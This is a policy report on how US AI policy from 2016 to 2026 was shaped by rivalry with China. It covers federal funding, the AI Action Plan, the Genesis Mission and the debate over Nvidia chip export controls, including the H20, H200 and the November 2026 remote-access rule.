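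Politicians risk little by disagreeing with the public about AI because few people vote on it. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Yet only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters in a poll that began eleven days later named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a July poll published by Puck (2026), the figure was 4%.

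Policymakers may also differ from the average voter. Across the seven countries they surveyed, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most members of Congress and senior officials belong to that group.

Even when a decision matches the polls, something else may have caused it. Most voters wanted stricter AI rules when the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but a failed compromise and one senator's concern for her own state's law also strongly influenced the vote.

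## What the federal government did to support AI

Presidents of both parties supported AI even though voters had not clearly asked the government to race China in it. The Obama White House published a strategy for federal AI research in October 2016, nine months before China's State Council published its own AI plan. Fear of China therefore can't have been the only reason for federal support, and later presidents gave several other reasons.

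### The first AI order and the Pentagon

On 11 February 2019, Trump signed his first executive order on AI, which created the American AI Initiative. He told research agencies to give AI priority in their budgets, share more government data and computing power with researchers, and help train workers, but gave them no new money. GovLoop's *Trump Executive Order US Must Lead on AI* introduces the order by describing China's heavy investment. In the order itself, Trump cited economic and national security as his reasons for wanting to lead and did not name China. In 2020 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture committed $140 million to the first seven national AI research institutes, and Congress soon wrote much of the initiative into law.

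The Pentagon was more open about China. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, asked technology companies to work with the armed forces and warned them of China's ambitions, according to Transformer. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, traced this concern to strategies that Trump's first administration wrote in 2017 and 2018 (Chivvis and Kahl, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, 2025). Biden's officials shared the concern, and in 2022 they called China the "pacing challenge," the military challenge against which the Pentagon measures its progress.

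The Pentagon more than doubled its requests for AI funding between 2021 and 2024, and those requests exclude most robotic weapons. It separately requested $1.7 billion for autonomous systems in 2021 and $13.4 billion for 2026, when most of the money was for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. Officials may have counted different things in the two years, but a nearly eightfold increase is too large to be explained by relabeling alone.

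The Pentagon also began buying from the companies that make frontier models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as Arbel and Tokson noted. By imperfect alignment he meant AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

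### Chips and security under Biden

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 was the largest federal spending decision covered in this report. Congress provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in grants for chip factories, and added a 25% tax credit for building them. Congress also authorised far larger sums for scientific research, but later appropriated much less than it had authorised.

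The CHIPS Act names China directly, barring companies that take its grants from significantly expanding their production of advanced chips there for ten years. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, received $6.6 billion towards its factories in Arizona, where it produced the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025. TSMC still depended on Taiwan for the advanced packaging that turns such wafers into finished chips. Trump called the law "horrible" and asked Congress to repeal it, but his administration kept most of the grants and converted Intel's into a government stake of about 10%.

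In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and asked the intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from spies. He also made the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) the government's main contact for voluntary tests. A companion document set limits on military and intelligence use, including a ban on using AI to remove human decisions from the launch of nuclear weapons. The memorandum came with no new money. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it as a way to stay ahead of China and warned that the United States could waste its lead by adopting AI too slowly.

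Trump's officials kept much of this programme. In 2026 Trump signed his own directive, NSPM-11, telling agencies to get faster access to advanced models, plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

### January 2025 and Stargate

On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Officials continued the work under Trump, and by April the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites. Trump later replaced Biden's order with his own.

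Trump broke most sharply with Biden on safety rules. On 20 January he revoked Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it. He did not name China when he stated his purposes for American dominance in AI, which the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security."

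Between the two orders, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to spend $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, and said the project would create over 100,000 jobs. He also called China a competitor and said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States.

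OpenAI had its first Stargate site running in Abilene, Texas, by September 2025. But Dodge and Hochberg wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026) that spending was well behind what the companies had announced. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of that part of the article and that they edited it.

### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest thing Trump has to a complete AI policy. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed its introduction. Its three themes are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Officials drew on more than 10,000 public responses, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed orders on data-centre permits, exports of American AI and political bias in models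 that the government buys.

The plan is subtitled *Winning the Race*, but commentators disagree about how much of it is about China. Dodge and Hochberg, who want Washington to deny China as much AI technology as possible, complain that it mentions China "exactly twice" and lacks a geopolitical perspective. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* concludes instead that beating China is the administration's top priority in AI.

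Counting the word "China" in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) understates the plan's attention to the country. The word appears in an instruction to test Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda, and in a comparison of American and Chinese power grids. "Chinese" appears three more times in the body of the plan, including in the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies." The plan also refers to foreign adversaries about 15 times, often in passages on chips and data centres where the term could refer mainly to China.

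*America's AI Action Plan* also discusses motives other than competition with China at length. It puts American workers first among the principles that apply to the whole plan, and it promises well-paid jobs, new medicines and a higher standard of living. When Trump launched the plan, he told technology executives that American workers would build the coming golden age and American energy would power it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). These promises suggest that Trump cared about more than China, though he may have made them only to win support.

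The plan invokes China most openly when it discusses electricity. It contrasts China's rapid construction with American energy capacity that has "stagnated since the 1970s." The contrast is fair for recent years, but American generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980, although demand stopped growing in the mid-2000s. According to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, Trump went further in his speech and promised to build as much new capacity as China that year. American developers had planned about 64 gigawatts for 2025, less than an eighth of what China added.

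The plan contained no money of its own, so its results depended on agencies' existing budgets and powers. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked its 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed, in the sense of a published administrative result | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| No public evidence either way | 33 |

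Agencies had done best on tasks they could finish by publishing something. CAISI tested Chinese models, and the government's purchasing agency negotiated deals that made it easier for other agencies to buy AI. The NSF announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, for which it would pay $380 million, and the Labor Department offered about $50 million for retraining.

Construction was much slower. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres and offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines. Officials put a data-centre expansion in Richmond, Virginia, on a fast track for federal permits, the first project of its kind to get that help. But the Wilson Center found no finished data centre, new power supply or shorter waiting time that it could credit to the plan. It blamed this mainly on how hard it has become to build anything large in the United States.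 A year is also very little time to permit and build a power line.

### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project proposal

Trump began his November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025) by describing "a race for global technology dominance." He also compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform where researchers could train AI models and use them to plan experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show that the platform could work on at least one.

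The Genesis Mission order provided no new funding. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for related projects. It also announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The first Genesis awards came to about 1% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was roughly $30 billion in today's money.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority when the Pentagon claims scarce supplies. It did not propose a budget.

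The commission called this a race with China but offered little evidence that Beijing had a comparable AGI programme. One of the proposal's main promoters was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of Palantir and later joined Trump's State Department. Congress has not created the proposed programme. Genesis borrowed the proposal's historical comparison, but it uses AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials and does not pay companies to reach AGI.

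### Early access, a forced withdrawal and an accord

By 2026, the federal government was promoting American AI models but had also become worried about how good they were at hacking. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but shelved it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a version on 2 June. BGR called it scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) described the two texts as nearly identical.

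In the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to agree with developers on a voluntary arrangement that would let the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. He also asked for a classified test of hacking ability and a clearing house where companies and officials could share software flaws. He ruled out any compulsory licence, a point stressed in the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which warns of "adversaries" without naming China. In the order's opening, Trump credited America's lead to its talented industry and to his refusal to burden it with regulation.

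Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Anthropic's leaders had reportedly told the White House in March that its new system was an "unstoppable weapon." According to the Wilson Center, officials restricted access for people who were not "US persons" after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The title of Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) implies that companies now needed something close to permission, despite what Trump had written in June.

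On 29 September Trump returned to voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding," which means no court can enforce it. The text leaves room for future laws, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person safety board and promised to support rapid construction of data centres despite local objections (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

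### Public money and private money

Federal spending on AI looks small compared with what companies spend. This table gives only a sense of scale, because it leaves out tax breaks and mixes one-year requests with multi-year programmes.

| Federal support | Amount |
|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants for factories | $39 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Funding offered for transmission lines | $1.9 billion |
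| Pentagon request for AI, 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| NSF share of automated laboratories | $380 million |
| First Genesis Mission projects | $320 million |
| Labor Department retraining grants | $50 million |

Together these come to about $57 billion, most of it for chips and drones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, a rate that would match that total in under five weeks. They were competing mainly with one another for customers, and there is little reason to think they would have stopped if China had no AI industry. China can therefore explain only a small part of total American investment in AI, even if it explains much of the government's share.

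Tax breaks may have been the federal government's largest financial help to AI companies. In July 2025 Congress let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestic research, which is worth a great deal to companies buying chips for data centres. It also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Congress would probably have passed the deductions anyway, since they apply to nearly every industry and Republicans had wanted them for years.

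Small sums can still matter where companies have little reason to invest. The NSF's shared computing programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, many of whom could not have paid for the chips themselves. Permits cost the government very little, but they also matter because none of the grants in the table would help a company whose data centre had no electricity. When Anthropic argued for faster approvals in 2025, it expected that training a frontier model would need a five-gigawatt data centre by 2028.

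### Whether this was a policy of speed

Much of the record fits a policy of winning by moving fast. Trump removed reporting rules, shortened environmental reviews and tried to block state AI laws, and Hegseth accepted less reliable systems in exchange for faster adoption. The Action Plan also contains safety measures, but these have moved more slowly. For example, it calls for new mechanisms to enforce the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from buying the materials to make a dangerous virus. More than a year later, the Wilson Center could find no such enforcement mechanism.

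Other decisions are harder to explain if the administration's priority was developing AI quickly. Trump asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half while protecting its AI research, and Congress refused most of the cut. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for many skilled foreign workers, a group AI laboratories depend on heavily. His officials halted work on several offshore wind farms while he was promising to match China's new electricity capacity, most of which was solar and wind.

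The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the strongest counterexample because it delayed leading American products. It lasted only 19 days, and officials presumably thought the danger justified the delay. Overall, the administration pursued speed most consistently when that meant fewer rules for companies. It was more willing to accept delay when speed conflicted with its views on immigration or wind power, or when a particular model frightened officials.

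### Which decisions China caused

If China had not been a competitor in AI, the CHIPS Act would probably have been much smaller, and its ban on expanding in China would not exist. Congress had another reason to act, because a chip shortage during the pandemic had idled American car factories. But its worry about relying on Taiwan for chips was largely a worry about China, which claims the island and might blockade or invade it.

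China is also a major reason for military spending on AI, because the Pentagon plans its forces around a possible war with it. Drone warfare in Ukraine would have pushed the armed forces towards autonomous weapons even without competition from China, though perhaps more slowly. Without that competition, CAISI would have had no Chinese models to test, and the commission set up to monitor China would not have proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

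The evidence that perceptions of China drove policy is weaker for deregulation. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." They did not cite China as a reason. Trump's advisers cited DeepSeek's R1 only after he had repealed the order. The evidence is similarly weak for data-centre permits. Companies needed electricity regardless of what China built, though the size of China's grid was a striking argument for supplying it quickly.

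Trump justified the Genesis Mission by citing the AI race with China, but the Energy Department had already been building supercomputers and using AI in its laboratories for years. China may have affected how urgently he presented the work more than whether the laboratories did it.

Problems with AI safety, not China, prompted the safety measures of 2026. Officials acted against Anthropic's models after partners found holes in their safeguards, and the Accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. But rivalry with China may have limited how far Trump would go. On the day of the Accord, The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) gave outpacing China and fueling the American economy as his two motives for supporting unfettered development. Either motive could explain why he asked the companies for promises instead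 of seeking a law from Congress.

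## Chip export controls: two ideas of how to stay ahead

Fear of China is the stated reason for American controls on AI chips, whereas with data-centre permits or deregulation that motive has to be inferred. Yet the same fear has led to opposite policies. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than three times the processing power limit set by Biden's officials. Both administrations said their decision was good for national security.

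### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Each step of making an AI chip depends on very few companies. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the chips on general sale, using software that also comes mainly from American companies. TSMC manufactures these chips in Taiwan. It needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and other equipment from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML relies on an American supplier, Cymer, for light sources.

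Washington can control advanced lithography machines much more easily than it can stop Chinese researchers from reading about a new algorithm. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing, and only one company makes them. The US foreign direct product rule can also require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American machines, so it needs American permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

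CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the Biden administration used these dependencies in sequence, blocking first the chips, then the tools for designing and making them, and then the components China would need to build such tools itself. An essay in Time explains that a ban on chip sales alone would have left China free to make the chips itself or buy them elsewhere.

### The thresholds and how Nvidia designed around them

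The first rules came out on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It required a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that met two conditions:

- The chip had a processing performance of at least 4,800. This is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.
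- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Laboratories train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links waste much of their speed.

The bureau also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or better and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Americans needed a licence to help such factories. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists this restriction as one of the rule's four main parts.

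Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but kept their full processing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by their processing performance and performance density, which is roughly processing performance divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a company could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones.

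The revised rule also covered some weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, these included chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoided both limits.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
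|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

In their first year, the controls hardly reduced the processing power of the chips China could buy. The later H20 was much worse for training than those chips, but its fast memory made it good at running existing models.

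### The case for denial

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind the rules three weeks before they appeared. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech at a summit of Eric Schmidt's think tank, he said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies. Schmidt's commission had asked for a two-generation lead in making chips. Sullivan thought that was no longer enough and said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

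Sullivan argued that a lead in these chips matters because so many other technologies depend on them. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and cited this as evidence that controls could weaken an adversary over time. He did not mention AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is decades away could accept his whole argument if they worry about China's armed forces.

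Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the version of the argument that depends on powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, he proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, so that its rivals would rather accept a share of AI's benefits than keep competing. The strategy fails if the adversaries can build equally good AI before the coalition gains that superiority, so denying them chips is essential.

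Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds a date to this argument. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center," by 2028. It argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage will compound once AI does much of the research. If Washington closes the remaining loopholes and stops distillation, Anthropic thinks the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. American companies would then feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and Washington could negotiate with Beijing about safety from a stronger position.

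Anthropic also wants to export American AI as widely as possible, so it disagrees with the other camp mainly over whether China should be a customer. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, compared Anthropic's paper to religious dogma and criticized the company as unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. That seems harsh for a paper with so many figures, but Anthropic does deal quickly with the most important objection, that the controls may have helped China's chip industry.

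### The case for adoption

David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, both start from that objection. Sacks wanted 80% of the world to use the American technology stack. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Most AI developers use CUDA, a programming platform that Nvidia built for its own chips. Opponents of the controls argue that if a Chinese laboratory can't buy those chips, it has to learn Huawei's tools instead. Its models may then run best on Huawei hardware, which would give a company in Brazil that wants a cheap Chinese model a reason to buy Huawei chips too. Huawei could spend the extra revenue on a better chip, while Nvidia would have less to spend on its own.

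Trump's officials adopted this reasoning. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to the American stack. When Commerce opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

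The argument is weakest where it moves from China to the rest of the world. Huawei can't supply many foreign customers while Chinese laboratories want more chips than it can make. Anthropic uses this shortage to argue the reverse, that selling American chips to China would meet demand there and free Huawei's chips for export. Anthropic's argument is more plausible while the shortage lasts. Once Huawei can make enough chips for both markets, its exports would no longer depend on American sales to China, and the habits of Chinese developers would matter more.

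### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's last major rule, was issued in January 2025 to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries were capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years, though trusted companies could qualify for more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

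The adoption camp thought the rule was backwards, because it rationed American chips in countries such as India and Saudi Arabia, where Huawei wanted to sell its own. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but never fully set one out, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026.

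Trump's policy towards China itself moved back and forth. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge. In July, after lobbying by Huang, officials promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The payment fits neither theory well. It did not make the chips less useful to China's armed forces, and it made selling them less profitable for Nvidia, which was supposed to be winning the market for America.

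On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and approved the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance. Chips for China would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would consider each application separately. A seller had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

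Hardly any H200s then shipped to China for months, mostly because of Beijing. Chinese officials told customs agents not to let the chips in, according to a Reuters report relayed by HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that an American enforcement official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none there. By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had American permission to buy the chip, but Nvidia had still shipped none, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

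Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim head, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Congress turns towards denial

By then a scandal had shifted opinion in Washington. Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia a few days earlier, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping to get restricted chips into China, which the company denies. Huang returned to his job within weeks.

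The administration tightened its own rules on 19 November. Commerce now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would need more than seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute for experiments, but would struggle to train a frontier model on a single cluster below the threshold. Commerce also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

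The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), still promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology." It also credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is odd for a measure in Commerce's own field. Days earlier, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) had reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

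Members of Congress wanted to go further. At Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Scott had just agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, whose terms Faisal (2026) set out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

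- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200's, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor their stocks.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened it so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

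In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. This time the House included all three bills in its final text, and as of 9 December Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bills still leave room for the adoption camp because they do not ban the H200 outright.

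### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In one case cited by Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than Nvidia's licensed sales in that final quarter. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed smuggling was happening but that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. Nobody knows the total, but researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024.

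Chinese companies could also use American chips without smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Until the Commerce Department changed the rules in November 2026, the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

Stockpiles also softened the effect of the export controls. Chinese companies bought H800s legally for months before the 2023 revision. According to Gregory Allen, who by then worked at CSIS, Huawei used intermediaries to get TSMC to make more than two million dies, the main pieces of silicon in its Ascend processors. TSMC had therefore done some of the work behind Huawei's apparent progress in making AI chips.

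Chinese chip companies had greatly increased their share of the home market by 2025, but Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces just 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These can both be true because Nvidia's output is also growing very fast. If Nvidia tripled its production in a year, Huawei could produce 50% more and still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's total.

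The export controls brought Huawei customers that state subsidies had failed to win. Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before 2022, as Anthropic points out, but Alibaba and Tencent still preferred Nvidia then. Beijing's own limits on imports later brought Huawei more customers. The share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from China has meanwhile fallen from over 20% to about 5%, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*. The adoption camp is therefore right that denial helped Huawei at home, though Huawei is still very far behind, as the denial camp argues.

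The controls have probably delayed some Chinese models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge." They have some reason to exaggerate, since they can blame slow progress on a shortage and may persuade Beijing to allow more imports. But they are in a good position to know, and their account fits what outsiders can see of their spending and chip supply.

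Blockport reported that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips for training and use. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a company can make its software work on Huawei's chips and still prefer Nvidia's for training.

Published test scores don't show a widening gap between American and Chinese models, and the best Chinese open models were closer behind American ones in November 2026 than in January 2025. Supporters of denying China chips reply that the gap would have closed completely without the controls, and that smuggling, rented compute and distillation explain why it didn't grow. They may be right, but someone who thinks compute matters less would have predicted the same scores.

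### How AGI timing divides the two camps

In January 2023, CNAS described the controls as a bet that impairing China's technology now was worth more than keeping leverage over China for later (CNAS 2023). It expected American chokepoints to weaken as other countries developed alternatives. Whether the bet is good depends largely on when the most important AI arrives.

Suppose, for illustration, that denial keeps China's AI a year further behind for as long as it depends on foreign chips, but leads it to make enough of its own chips by 2031 instead of 2035. If AGI arrives in 2028, the United States has the extra year's lead when it matters most. If AGI arrives in 2033, China already has its own supply, and the United States has lost its leverage and years of sales. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the chips withheld. Sriram Krishnan, who helped shape Trump's export policy,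 called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Sullivan is a partial exception because his military argument for denial applies over a longer period, though it also weakens once China can make its own chips.

The denial camp's forecast will be easy to check in 2028. If AI has not become transformative by then and Huawei is catching up with Nvidia, the bet will look bad. The November 2026 rule will provide an earlier test. It gives foreign data centres that already provide Chinese companies with significant compute until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If Commerce enforces the rule and Chinese models are still only two or three months behind a year later, compute matters less than Anthropic believes, unless smuggling has made up the difference.

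The adoption camp's approach has already had one bad result, in China. Washington offered China the H200, but Beijing kept most Chinese companies from buying it for much of 2026, so the offer couldn't make them dependent on American chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chip because it wanted semiconductor independence. Huang's supporters can answer that the 2022 controls had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, in which case the offer came three years too late. The approach has a better chance in countries where buyers are free to choose. But if customers in the Gulf or Brazil run Kimi or DeepSeek on Nvidia chips, the United States will have sold them hardware without getting them to adopt the whole American stack.

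## How Beijing reads American policy and answers it

By 2018, some senior Chinese officials had already concluded that China should not rely on American chips, though Jensen Huang's supporters think Beijing learned this from the 2022 controls. The officials had been studying American AI policy for even longer. Gregory Allen met Chinese officials, military researchers and executives on four trips in the second half of 2018. He reported in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese government bodies routinely translated American reports on AI and passed them around. One influential state think tank had summarised a report that Allen co-wrote.

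### The American sources of the 2017 plan

In 2014, with China and Russia catching up, the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a clear military lead through learning systems, autonomous weapons and closer teamwork between people and machines. The first offset had been nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robert Work, the main champion of the third, called three years later for a national response to China's AI plan.

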